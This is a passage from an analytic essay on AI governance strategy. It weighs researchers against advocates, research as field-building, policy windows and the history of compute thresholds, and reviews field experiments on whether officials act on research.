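The present split gives an influence of √(55.75 × 202.5), or about 106. An even split of the same 258 or so people would give about 129, roughly a fifth more. That would mean moving 73 people into advocacy, but the first 20 would achieve about half the gain, raising influence to about 118, because an extra advocate adds most when advocates are scarce.

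An even split is best only because the formula gives both kinds of work equal weight. More generally, influence could be Aᵃ × Rᵇ, where a and b are the weights on advocacy and research and add up to 1. The best ratio of researchers to advocates is then b divided by a, so the present ratio is best only if research has about 3.6 times the weight of advocacy.

Charbel-Raphaël would like something closer to an even split, or perhaps three advocates for every researcher. With equal weights, a three-to-one split gives about 112, hardly better than today's split. Three to one beats an even split only if advocacy matters at least 1.7 times as much as research.

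The formula treats all influence as good, so a campaign for a harmful rule counts as much as a campaign for a sensible one. It doesn't allow for negative influence, although clumsy lobbying might turn a political party against a whole subject. It leaves out everyone else who lobbies on AI, including the companies, whose opposition might make an extra advocate more valuable or make her efforts hopeless. It also assumes that a researcher who changes jobs becomes an average advocate.

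Nobody has a good estimate of what an average advocate achieves, either. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy reported over 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and said three offices had accepted edits to draft bills, but admitted nobody really knew the group's impact. Charbel-Raphaël cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He expects one meeting with a minister's chief of staff to do almost nothing, and concludes that advocates must repeat themselves. The same evidence could suggest that advocacy takes a lot of resources, though experiments on policymakers would be a better guide than experiments on voters.

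### Objections to moving researchers into advocacy

Green-Lowe's description of researchers counts against retraining them as advocates. He says the best advocates are extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and quickly sense what they feel, and that few people who choose research are like this. He answers that a slow start is acceptable when advocates are so scarce, and that advocacy groups can pay recruiters about a fifth of a new employee's salary to find experienced people. The second answer is better, but it is a reason for funders to spend money differently and would leave most researchers in research.

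Some readers of *An Activist View of AI Governance* argued that politicians listen because of research. They pointed to AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might cause great harm within a few years, which the American vice-president reportedly read. Most of the work behind it was research. They also said that Yoshua Bengio, an eminent computer scientist, has more influence on AI safety than a large number of full-time campaigners.

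Green-Lowe replied that the main text of AI 2027 is advocacy, with a good ending and a bad one, and that the research is on secondary pages for readers who want it. He would like more researchers to write that way. He also thinks the first eminent scientist to support a policy can greatly improve its chances, and that by the tenth, each new supporter mostly just adds to a survey count.

But advocacy of this kind still needs research behind it. Another reader said that congressional staff ask why programmers can't just write the right goals into a model, and that many professional lobbyists have no useful answer. This reader thought the researchers behind the scenario should now spend less time on research and more in meetings with officials. Having the same people do research and advocacy seems better than splitting the work between two professions, at least for people who are good at both.

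Whether the advocates are asking for the right things is harder to settle. The policy analyst Dean Ball worries that acting early will lock in bad rules, and he wants at most light regulation because he has little trust in the American government. Charbel-Raphaël thinks the disagreement is mainly about how likely disaster is. He argues that if AI has about a one in two chance of taking over, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law.

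Green-Lowe defends modest measures such as audits and whistleblower protection. He estimates that his group's stricter proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He compares this with a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion even if a life is worth only $1 million. The arithmetic is correct, but he assumed the 0.1%. Research is needed to find out whether a particular audit rule would reduce the risk by that much, or at all.

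One reader of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* objected that today's safety tests may not work on AI systems that keep learning after release, so campaigners could win a law that requires the wrong tests. Charbel-Raphaël answered that companies will provide the data that would reveal such a failure only if the law requires it. This is a good answer if the law is easy to revise. Green-Lowe's group had proposed a federal office that would keep updating the technical thresholds, but he accepts that parts of a law may still go out of date.

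Delay is also risky because regulations take years to put in place. In May 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that a bill with massive support could lead to working regulations by October 2027. Without that support, which might take three years to build, he expected none before 2030. Anyone who thinks the danger may arrive sooner has a strong reason to start policy work before the research is complete.

Campaigning early can also backfire. After California failed to enact SB 1047, an AI safety bill, the analyst Anton Leicht warned that politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for such laws was weak. Green-Lowe thinks opposition will appear whenever someone introduces a serious bill, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024 and at least one would notice it. A reader replied that outside lobbyists usually serve many clients, and that several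 from one firm had represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group that year. Green-Lowe is still right on the narrower point that a bill on this subject will not go through Congress unnoticed. His claim that about four hours of training per person is enough to keep advocates from sounding partisan is less convincing, because it is his impression from one small organisation.

Charbel-Raphaël takes another drawback more seriously because he has experienced it. International bodies invite CeSIA partly because they regard it as a serious technical organisation, and groups that only campaign get less access. He suggests that some organisations work inside institutions while others press from outside. Some researchers would then have to stay out of campaigns, as van der Vossen wants, but their reason would be to keep their access.

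Charbel-Raphaël would judge work on AI governance by "minds moved", a standard that an advocate can meet with a bad argument. His own essay shows the risk. To measure how rarely organisations discuss the most serious dangers, he searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for exact words, and found "takeover" in only one. A reader used an AI model to search for the idea instead, and found 108 submissions, about 7%, that raised loss of control or similar concerns. Charbel-Raphaël added the correction to his essay. He also reread 64 submissions, found about nine that discussed the danger in existential terms, and kept his claim that fewer than 1% of all submissions do so. The evidence improved without a journal's involvement, but only because a reader was willing to check a figure that supported a popular conclusion.

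## The case for preparing experts and ideas in advance

A minister who wants a rule on AI testing by the summer can't wait four years for an expert to finish her doctorate. Some people who study catastrophic risks therefore think that research matters mainly because it trains experts and introduces officials to ideas before a decision comes up. On this view, a paper that no official reads may still have been worth writing because of what its author learned.

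### Dafoe's two models of research

Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, says research influences decisions in two stages. Research produces assets, and someone such as a general, a chief executive, an activist or an AI researcher later uses them to make an important decision. These assets can include technical solutions, a shared sense of what the dangers are, and advisers whom a head of state already trusts.

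Dafoe uses the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable for its written answers to specific questions. This view works well when the problem is clear. For example, funders of Covid vaccine research wanted a usable vaccine and could tell whether they had got one. Dafoe thinks researchers help to sustain the product model, because a concrete story about results helps them win grants and their careers depend on publications.

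Dafoe's field-building model also includes the benefits of the work that goes into a paper. The researcher learns more about the subject, meets people from other disciplines, and gains standing that makes officials more willing to talk to her. A junior colleague learns how to do research, and her supervisor finds out whether she is good at it. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets like these. If he is right, a funder who judges a project only by its paper counts about a fifth of its value. For technical work on AI safety, he puts the paper's share higher, but still below half.

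The 80% figure is a guess with no calculation behind it, and it is unclear what one would measure to check it. Dafoe also developed his ideas in conversation with people at the Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI, which stood to gain if funders began paying for people as well as answers.

He doubts the product model mainly because plans made far ahead seldom fit the situation that arises. His example is an international agreement to control AI during an intense military competition. Nobody knows which governments will be strong, what the technology will look like or what people will fear, so he expects almost any plan written many years early to fail. But the person who tried to write it will still know which complications to look for.

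Dafoe compares this to nuclear weapons. In 1913, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and some of their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee a dangerous arms race. But when governments tried to agree on international control in 1945 and 1946, much depended on things Wells could not have known, such as Soviet and American bargaining over Eastern Europe. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical knowledge of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost blocked it, and Bernard Baruch, in Dafoe's account, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts who can adapt what they know and have the trust of those in power. But the example shows the limits of his advice, since the attempt at control failed even though some excellent experts took part.

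Dafoe's practical advice is fairly conventional. He thinks researchers should usually still try to produce good papers, just as governments choose basic research on its merits even though they justify the expense by the skills and businesses it produces. He also accepts that the product model fits better once a problem is urgent and somebody needs a text, such as a constitution for a new institution. Since he wrote this in 2020, governments have started writing AI rules, so by his own reasoning the written product should now count for more than his estimate implies.

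### Policy windows

Dafoe wants people to be ready "when the time comes". In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain what determines that timing, drawing on his study of the American federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his theory that problems, proposals and politics move separately, like three streams. Kingdon rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, examine the options and pick the best one.

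Attention shifts suddenly between problems, often after a disaster or a sharp change in a statistic that people care about. Proposals develop much more slowly, among researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and lobbyists. These specialists try out ideas on one another by "going to lunch, circulating papers, publishing articles", as Kingdon puts it in an extract on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page. They revise a proposal, sometimes for years, until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to their colleagues. Meanwhile, political conditions change with elections, lobbying and the public mood.

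A policy window opens when people are worried about a problem, a workable proposal exists, and those in power have a reason to adopt it. Some windows are predictable, such as an annual budget, while others follow a catastrophe. Cairney and Zahariadis say that most close before anyone uses them. If a window lasts six months and a good proposal takes three years to develop, only people who started early can use it. Kingdon also thought that policymakers may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution exists. If so, a prepared proposal could help keep the window open.

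Knowing which proposals to prepare is much harder. Suppose an institute has prepared ten, and each has a one in ten chance of being used in a policy window before it goes out of date. If the chances are independent, the probability that officials use at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Preparing them is probably worthwhile, but most will look like wasted effort, and there is a 35% chance that all of them will. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one election can help several proposals or rule them all out.

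Preparing a document may also not be enough. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews later research that splits Kingdon's window in two. A proposal, or sometimes only a promise to do something, first has to get onto the government's agenda. Politicians then have to bargain over it and adopt it, and different people may be in charge by then. Somebody has to be able to revise the proposal quickly when a party objects to part of it. Signé also cites the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that a crisis doesn't automatically open a window, and that it helps to have organised groups ready to act.

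Kingdon and Dafoe are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Dafoe expects a blueprint to fail if it is written and then set aside, while Kingdon's specialists keep changing their proposals in response to criticism. The practitioner who said that off-the-shelf AI policies don't really exist could also accept this kind of preparation, as long as the people who know the proposal come with it.

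### How compute thresholds became law

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. This idea appeared in a research paper in July 2023 and in an American executive order that October, so it is a good test of the view.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Most are floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ of them in a week. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 10,000 chips a year. Regulators like the measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But it is only a rough guide to danger. Heim and Koessler, who were both at GovAI, recommend using it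 as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

The July paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report them, and ways to enforce both. They suggested identifying these models by starting with those trained using a very large amount of compute, but admitted that their definition of such models wasn't yet precise enough for a regulator to use.

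Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, share the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave, and report how they protected the models from theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order still set a precedent by showing that the government could run such a reporting system, though nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to cheat.

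The European Union set a lower figure in its AI Act, which won final approval in May 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. This threshold is in force, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would close the tenfold gap between the two figures in about twenty months.

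### What did research contribute?

There is evidence that researchers advised the government on the American order. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee questioned the head of RAND about the think tank's part in drafting the order, in a letter posted by the committee (2024). The senator cited a report in *Politico* that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts, above all for section 4, which contained the reporting rule. The senator also claimed that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier.

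The letter accuses RAND of helping the government to censor Americans, so it may exaggerate RAND's role. But it reports that a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND therefore seems to have advised on the order, even if the two sides disagree about how much. The letter doesn't show who suggested using compute, or who chose 10²⁶.

The figure itself may have little basis in research. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* repeats a *Time* report that an official said the government had set the threshold to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. If that third-hand account is right, officials chose the number based on which models it would cover, not because a study had found that models become dangerous at 10²⁶.

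The evidence linking the July paper to the order is mostly timing. The paper combined compute and reporting duties three months before the order did, which is better evidence than a claim of influence made afterwards. But officials who needed something they could count before training began had few choices, so the government might have settled on compute without reading any of the papers. Heim and Koessler say that other measures, such as tests of what a model can do, track risk better but are much harder to obtain early.

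The July paper came out early enough to have influenced the AI Act, but the dates don't show that it did. The final text also differs from what Heim and Koessler recommend. They would not count fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, because it usually adds little compute and is impractical to track. It likely does count under the Act, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

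Governments seem to have prompted much of the research. Heim and Koessler name only four works that suggest compute thresholds, and two of those date from 2024, after the American order. Officials therefore had few finished studies to draw on, though a few people had partly developed the idea. This fits Dafoe's emphasis on people better than it fits the view that a proposal was ready to be copied into law.

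The idea of a compute threshold is also becoming outdated. *Beyond Training* points out that a model may need only a hundredth of the training compute for the same ability if it does more calculation while answering questions, and that neither the order nor the Act dealt with this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the most advanced AI by what it can do and sets no compute threshold. Somebody will have to revise the European rule, and an official who understands why it was set at 10²⁵ will be more useful for that than the original papers. The rule's adoption doesn't show whether it has made anyone safer.

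### A call for technical people

In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argue for preparing both tools and people. They compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what AI researchers could do, and found that many rules relied on methods that did not exist. For instance, governments wanted companies to report large training runs but had no way to check whether a company was carrying one out. For many kinds of risk, nobody had developed a test.

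Reuel and colleagues ask AI researchers to work on these gaps and to work more closely with policymakers. They say that fewer than 1% of new American AI doctorates went into government, compared with over 65% who went into industry, though their source dates from 2017. They also cite the case of a piece of software on the Boeing 737. Engineers at the American aviation regulator did not fully understand the software and wrongly classed it as low-risk, so it avoided closer scrutiny. Investigators later implicated it in two crashes.

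A researcher can help while keeping her job by joining an advisory panel or a body that writes technical standards, though Reuel and colleagues admit this may delay tenure. She can also move into government, sometimes through a fellowship, but they acknowledge that this usually means a lower salary. Unlike Dafoe, they emphasize specific research products, such as a way to verify training runs. Their survey makes a good case that governments lacked these tools, but it doesn't compare well-staffed regulators with poorly staffed ones, so it can't show how much hiring more technical people would improve the rules.

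### Can anyone test this view?

The main objection is that researchers can defend almost any work this way after the fact. A researcher might spend five years on the meaning of the word "agent" without any official reading her work. She can say that she trained two students, that she is now a better adviser, or that the policy window hasn't opened yet. If it opens and officials choose something else, she can say that the field was still too small. Each answer could be true, but she would have one available whatever happened, even if the five years were wasted.

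Kingdon's account has the same problem. Cairney and Zahariadis report the complaint that researchers invoke windows only to explain policy changes that have already happened. They also cite other scholars' count of 311 applications of his framework between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, and say that few stay faithful to his original concepts. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) thinks the flexibility of the framework's concepts is both the reason for its popularity and its weakness.

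Cairney and Zahariadis propose five hypotheses to make the idea testable. One is that an issue is more likely to reach the top of the agenda if a skilled advocate can point to an existing solution that specialists already like while a policy window is open. To test this, a researcher would have to decide what counts as a window before knowing how it ended, then compare the windows in which such a solution existed with those in which it didn't.

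An institute could keep a similar record of its own work. It would write down in advance which decisions it was preparing for, which proposals and people it hoped would matter, and how likely it thought each was to play a part by a given year. When a government announced a relevant bill, an outsider would ask the officials which documents they had used, whom they had phoned, and what they would have done without them. The institute would publish its misses along with its successes. The case for preparing in advance would fail if officials did just as well with advice they had found at short notice.

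One institute probably wouldn't have enough proposals to settle the question. If it had ten and correctly gave each a one in ten chance of being used, officials would still use none of them about 35% of the time. With fifty proposals, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time, so several institutes would need to pool their records, perhaps for a decade. The influence of experts would be harder to track than that of proposals, because an adviser may change a decision in a conversation that nobody writes down.

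The July 2023 paper is a partial record of this kind for compute thresholds, because it put the idea in writing before the order. Early drafts of the order would help show who first included the 10²⁶ threshold, and the officials involved could say what they would have used instead.

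## Whether policymakers act on research

People who disagree about what research should aim at often also disagree about why officials ignore so much of it. Officials may not know the findings, in which case a good summary would help. They may lack a researcher they trust to explain the findings, as Caplan's theory of two communities suggests, in which case introducing them to one would help. Or their organisation may carry on as before, regardless of what its staff know or whom they trust. Several research teams have tested these explanations, though on policies far less contentious than AI regulation.

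### A 45-minute talk for Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that policymakers' ignorance of research matters comes from Brazil, where mayors are directly elected and can decide a good deal on their own. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments there, covering 2,150 municipalities.

In one experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They then offered each official the result of a real evaluation, revealing only its location and sample size beforehand. Officials could pay with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and on average they would give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result typically revised their guess part of the way towards it, although about a quarter didn't change it at all.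 They showed no tendency to favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

The officials trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than they should have. In a simple model of rational learning, the weight a reader gives a study, relative to their prior guess, is proportional to its sample size. A Colombian study was about eleven times the size of a Jamaican one, but officials gave it less than twice the weight.

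The other experiment tested whether information changes policy. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors who were about to start a term attended a convention in Brasília. Hjort and colleagues picked 881 of them at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor showed an example, reported what trials had found and handed out a short brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached somebody in 81% of them. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points.

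To get this estimate, Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the others and attributed the difference to those who attended. Inviting a mayor therefore raised adoption by only about 4 points, which is the more useful figure for anyone planning such a session. The estimate for attending is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 21 points.

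Three findings make it more likely that the effect was real. Finance staff, who had less reason to flatter the organisers, gave almost the same answers as mayors. They also had a more accurate idea of how well the letters work, so the information had probably spread within the town hall. The session had no effect on electronic purchasing, which it didn't cover.

Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether the trials persuaded the mayors or a recommendation alone from the same trusted hosts would have worked as well. If it would have, a campaigner with a good reputation could replace the researcher. Hjort and colleagues also deliberately chose a policy that was cheap, easy and not obviously controversial.

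### What American cities did with their own results

If officials helped to run a study, ignorance of it can't explain much of any failure to act on it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to official letters and emails. One trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version. On average, the new messages increased the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

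DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking every department what it had done since its trial, and found that the cities later used a tested message after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The results should have been easy to adopt, because city staff had helped write the messages, any legal or political objections had come up before the trial, and each city received a short report and a presentation. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff members who mentioned the results remembered them correctly.

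The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted a message after 30% of the trials with a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those with no improvement. When DellaVigna and colleagues divided the trials into thirds by effect size, adoption rose from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third. Those percentages represent only about four and nine trials, so the difference could be due to chance, but a sample this small could also hide a real influence of the evidence.

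The best predictor of adoption was whether the city was already sending some version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted a new version in 14 of the 21 cases where they were, but kept a message introduced by the trial in only 6 of 52 cases. Before publishing the results, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of similar units, to predict them. The forecasters expected the two adoption rates to differ by 11 percentage points, but they differed by 55. Cities even dropped two new messages that had raised the outcome by more than 20 points.

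DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. An existing letter has a budget and somebody whose job is to send it, so changing the wording is easy. When a trial of a new letter ends, nobody has that job unless a manager creates it. The gap between existing and new messages was similar online, where sending costs almost nothing, and it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. Printing costs and badly run cities are therefore unlikely explanations. But nobody assigned cities at random to test existing or new messages, and officials may have cared more about the ones they were already sending.

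DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would help them adopt messages that work. Employees rated having their leaders make it a priority above money, staff and training, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders lowest. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that cities got only about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

### Does it help to know a researcher?

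Interviews with legislators suggest that they would like more contact with academics. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, those interviewed thought closer ties with universities would make them less reliant on lobbyists, and one said "It would be great if academics contacted us more". Saying so is easy, but a pilot project in Congress suggests that at least some of the demand is real. The project matched researchers with ten congressional offices, which led to 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

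A randomised trial in 2019 tested the full version of that project, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. The trial, reported in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021), enrolled 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Programme staff asked each office in the intervention group what it was working on in child and family policy. They then trained researchers with relevant expertise, introduced them to the office and helped them respond to its requests. Control offices received publicly available research materials.

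Over the next six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills and resolutions on children and families, of which 108 used the language of research. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3% more intervention offices than control offices introduced at least one of these 108. Staff in the intervention offices also placed 7% more value on research as a way of understanding issues (conceptual use). They did not value it more for deciding what to do (instrumental use) or for defending a position (symbolic use, which Crowley and colleagues call "tactical").

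This is good evidence that arranged meetings change what congressional staff write, but weaker evidence that they change decisions. A bill could count as using research if it cited a study or merely called for one. Most bills never become law, and the trial did not track whether these did. The 7% difference is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it was the only clear difference among the three attitudes. If the programme affected none of them, and they varied independently, there would still be about a 14% chance that at least one passed the usual significance test.

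Social Science Space's *connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024) also overstates the finding. It reports that legislators who received researchers' support introduced "23% more bills" that refer to research, but the trial counted offices that introduced at least one such bill, so an office that introduced five counted only once.

A Canadian trial of knowledge brokers, who carry questions and findings between researchers and decision-makers, is more discouraging. Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, recruited 108 of Canada's 141 public health departments, all of which had to promote healthy body weight in children. They divided the departments at random into three groups of 36:

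- One group had access to an online registry of research reviews, with short summaries.
- Another had the registry and also received seven weekly emails, each linking to a review relevant to the manager's current decisions.
- The last had the registry, the emails and a broker, who contacted managers at least monthly, offered a visit of a day or two, and trained staff to find and judge research.

The main outcome was managers' own ratings, from one to seven, of how much research had influenced a recent decision. Ratings rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Dobbins and colleagues also counted how many of eleven well-supported policies each department was using. The email group gained about 1.7 policies relative to the registry group, while the broker group gained none.

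The email group's gain may be partly luck, because it began the year with about one policy fewer than the others and may just have been catching up. By the end it was only about 0.7 policies ahead of the registry group. Still, *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, a review that covered five randomised trials, found that this trial was the only one in which any group changed its practice more than another.

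The trial also doesn't prove that brokers are useless. One full-time broker served 30 departments, and nearly a third of them engaged little or not at all. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that a year may have been too short, and that training staff may have slowed their decisions. The broker seemed to help departments that placed little value on research and to do nothing, or even harm, in those that already valued it. That pattern is plausible, since an official who reads reviews anyway mainly needs the right one at the right time. But Dobbins and colleagues found it by splitting a small sample after the main result came out null, so it needs testing in another trial. Bodies that act as brokers, such as the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, can't assume that contact alone will change what a department does.

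Experiments with email are much cheaper to repeat. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four quick trials in which researchers emailed fact sheets to state legislators and to state and federal staff. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee most often increased engagement, though recipients who engage with a fact sheet may still not act on it.

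### What a policy citation shows

Researchers who want to show influence without running an experiment can count how often policy documents cite their papers. Overton, a database launched in 2019, automatically finds references in policy documents and matches them to a register of scholarly publications. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 17.5 million documents Overton held in June 2025 and found that only 7.7% had any scholarly references. The average was 1.4 references per document, but a few documents had thousands.

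Policy documents cite some fields much more than others. In *Does public policy and administration research influence governance?*, Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann looked up papers from 41 journals of public administration, a subject whose natural readers work in government. The share of papers cited in at least one policy document peaked at 45% in 2005 and has fallen since. Murat and colleagues mention an earlier count, from a different database, in which policy documents had cited about 1.1% of 12.3 million papers from all fields published between 2012 and 2018.

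Haunschild and colleagues think the most likely reason for the decline since 2005 is that academics now publish far more papers on public administration, many of them for other academics. Recent papers have also had less time to be cited, so the decline doesn't have to mean that governments have lost interest. It is more troubling that think tanks are more likely than governments to cite this research. Haunschild and colleagues see think tanks as intermediaries that turn academic ideas into recommendations. That may be true, but a citation in a think tank's report doesn't show that any official read it.

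Overton counts think tanks as policy sources, so if a researcher at an AI policy institute publishes a paper and a colleague cites it in the institute's next report, this can register as a policy citation even if nobody outside the institute has read either document. If a ministry cites the paper, someone there probably knew of it, but they may have cited it to reject it or to support a decision the minister had already made. The citation alone doesn't show whether the ministry's use of the research was instrumental or symbolic.

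Much of the influence research has on policy also goes uncited. Laws seldom have footnotes, so a paper could have persuaded the White House to use a compute threshold without the executive order citing it. The problem is probably worse for AI safety than for older fields, because many of its ideas first appear in preprints, blog posts and institute reports, which Overton's software may not recognise as scholarly references. A low citation count is therefore poor evidence that research had no effect. If policy documents cite a paper often, that is a reason to ask officials what they did with it.

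Chen and Metcalf note in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* that the word "sociotechnical" has become more common in AI policy documents. Researchers use it for the idea that nobody can understand a technology separately from the society that uses it. The spread of the word might be an early sign of conceptual use, in which research changes how policymakers think, but an agency can put the word in a strategy without changing how it tests models.

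In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) use two case studies to examine how sociotechnical research enters AI governance. They argue that the common advice to simply "translate" findings for policymakers overlooks how complicated policymaking is, and that research gains influence through meaningful relationships. Three of the four authors work at Data & Society, which published Chen and Metcalf's brief, so they have an interest in the success of such research. Case studies can show how a relationship helps, but two are too few to show how often relationships fail. In the Canadian trial, managers had a broker for a year with no change on average.

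### Ignorance, relationships or inertia?

The Brazilian and American studies are easiest to reconcile when set side by side.

| Officials | Knew the findings? | Worked with researchers? | Already had a routine to change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors in the control group | Some | No | Some | 32% sent reminders |
| Brazilian mayors who attended the session | Yes | No | Some | About 10 points higher |
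| American cities testing a new message | Yes | Yes | No | 12% kept it |
| American cities revising an existing message | Yes | Yes | Yes | 67% adopted a change |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one study covered any tax reminder and the other covered particular messages. But knowing the results and having worked with the researchers was clearly not enough for American officials, who still dropped nearly nine in ten of the new messages. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was more persuasive in municipalities that were already sending taxpayers something, although they say another model could explain the pattern. They cite a similar finding from a study of 41 trials funded by the American aid agency, in which innovations were more likely to spread if they used established channels.

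A rough calculation suggests that an existing routine might matter more to adoption than a large effect. If cities had adopted new messages as often as changes to existing ones, they would have adopted about 49 of the 73. If instead every trial had produced an effect as large as those in the top third, and cities had adopted the results at the same rate as they did for those trials, they would have adopted about 28. This assumes both correlations are causal, which they may not be. Even so, a researcher working with a city would probably do better to find out who will send the letter next year than to double the sample.

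Officials' ignorance of research still matters where a routine exists and an official can act alone. A talk takes only 45 minutes, so it could be worthwhile even if just 4 more municipalities in every hundred invited act on the research. The evidence that relationships with researchers help is more mixed. The congressional trial suggests that they change how legislators' staff think and write, but the Canadian trial found no average benefit for managers choosing programmes. Legislators' staff may gain more from a researcher's help because they draft new text all the time, whereas a health department has to keep running whatever it adopts. Neither trial was designed to test that explanation.

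### From reminder letters to catastrophic risks

The same 45-minute talk would probably change fewer decisions about AI than about taxes. Several trials have measured the effect of tax reminder letters, and nobody lobbies against them. If the letters don't work, a mayor loses only the postage and can stop sending them the next year. A minister deciding whether to make AI companies test their models may face objections from those companies, and a mistaken rule may last for years. No trial can show how much the rule would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

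The mayors hadn't heard of findings that already existed, but on catastrophic risks direct evidence is lacking and experts often disagree about what the findings are. An official who reads a better summary may therefore mostly learn that they disagree. If ministers resemble the Brazilian officials, they will trust a large study more than a small one, but by less than the difference in size justifies. They could then be too impressed by a single striking laboratory demonstration of an AI model misbehaving, or by a single reassuring test.

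The mayors' fair-mindedness may not carry over to AI either. They showed no confirmation bias when judging evidence about early childhood programmes, but the American voters in Cohen's experiments followed their party once they knew its position. Officials might assess evidence about AI fairly until the parties take opposite sides.

Research on catastrophic risks also lacks the local angle that officials value. In a 2017 survey cited by *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking*, 93% of state mental health officials called relevance to their own state's residents a "very important" feature of research. In field experiments in the United States and Britain, policymakers engaged more with summaries that used data from their own area. A researcher can tell a senator how many children in her state need treatment, but an estimate of the risk of human extinction is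 the same for every state. The researcher could instead describe what an engineered pandemic would do to the state's hospitals, but that would depend on more assumptions.

The finding about inertia probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on a policy being popular or cheap. If a city couldn't keep sending a letter its own staff had written and tested, a ministry seems unlikely to set up a new inspection office because of a paper. Research should have a better chance when it changes something that already operates. The European Union already has a compute threshold, for example, so revising the figure would require far less new administration than the original rule did. Governments do create new bodies, often after a crisis, and if researchers can influence a body's routines at the start, those routines may last.

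City employees wanted their leaders to make the change a priority, which gives some support to people who want more advocacy, since advocates try to change what leaders care about. But none of these studies tested lobbying, and Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates doesn't show whether it works. DellaVigna and colleagues also studied cases in which nobody opposed the change, so their results don't show how much priority a leader would have to give an AI law to pass it over companies' opposition.

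Somebody could repeat the congressional trial on AI policy by introducing researchers to some offices at random and comparing those offices' bills, amendments and votes with those of the other offices. If 32% of offices would take some step without the introduction and 42% would with it, the same difference as in Brazil, the trial would need about 360 offices in each group, or 720 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Congress has only 535 voting members. A trial among the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States could be large enough, and Crowley and colleagues' collaborators have already tried the approach with about 20 legislators in Texas.

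## Whether to wait for peer review

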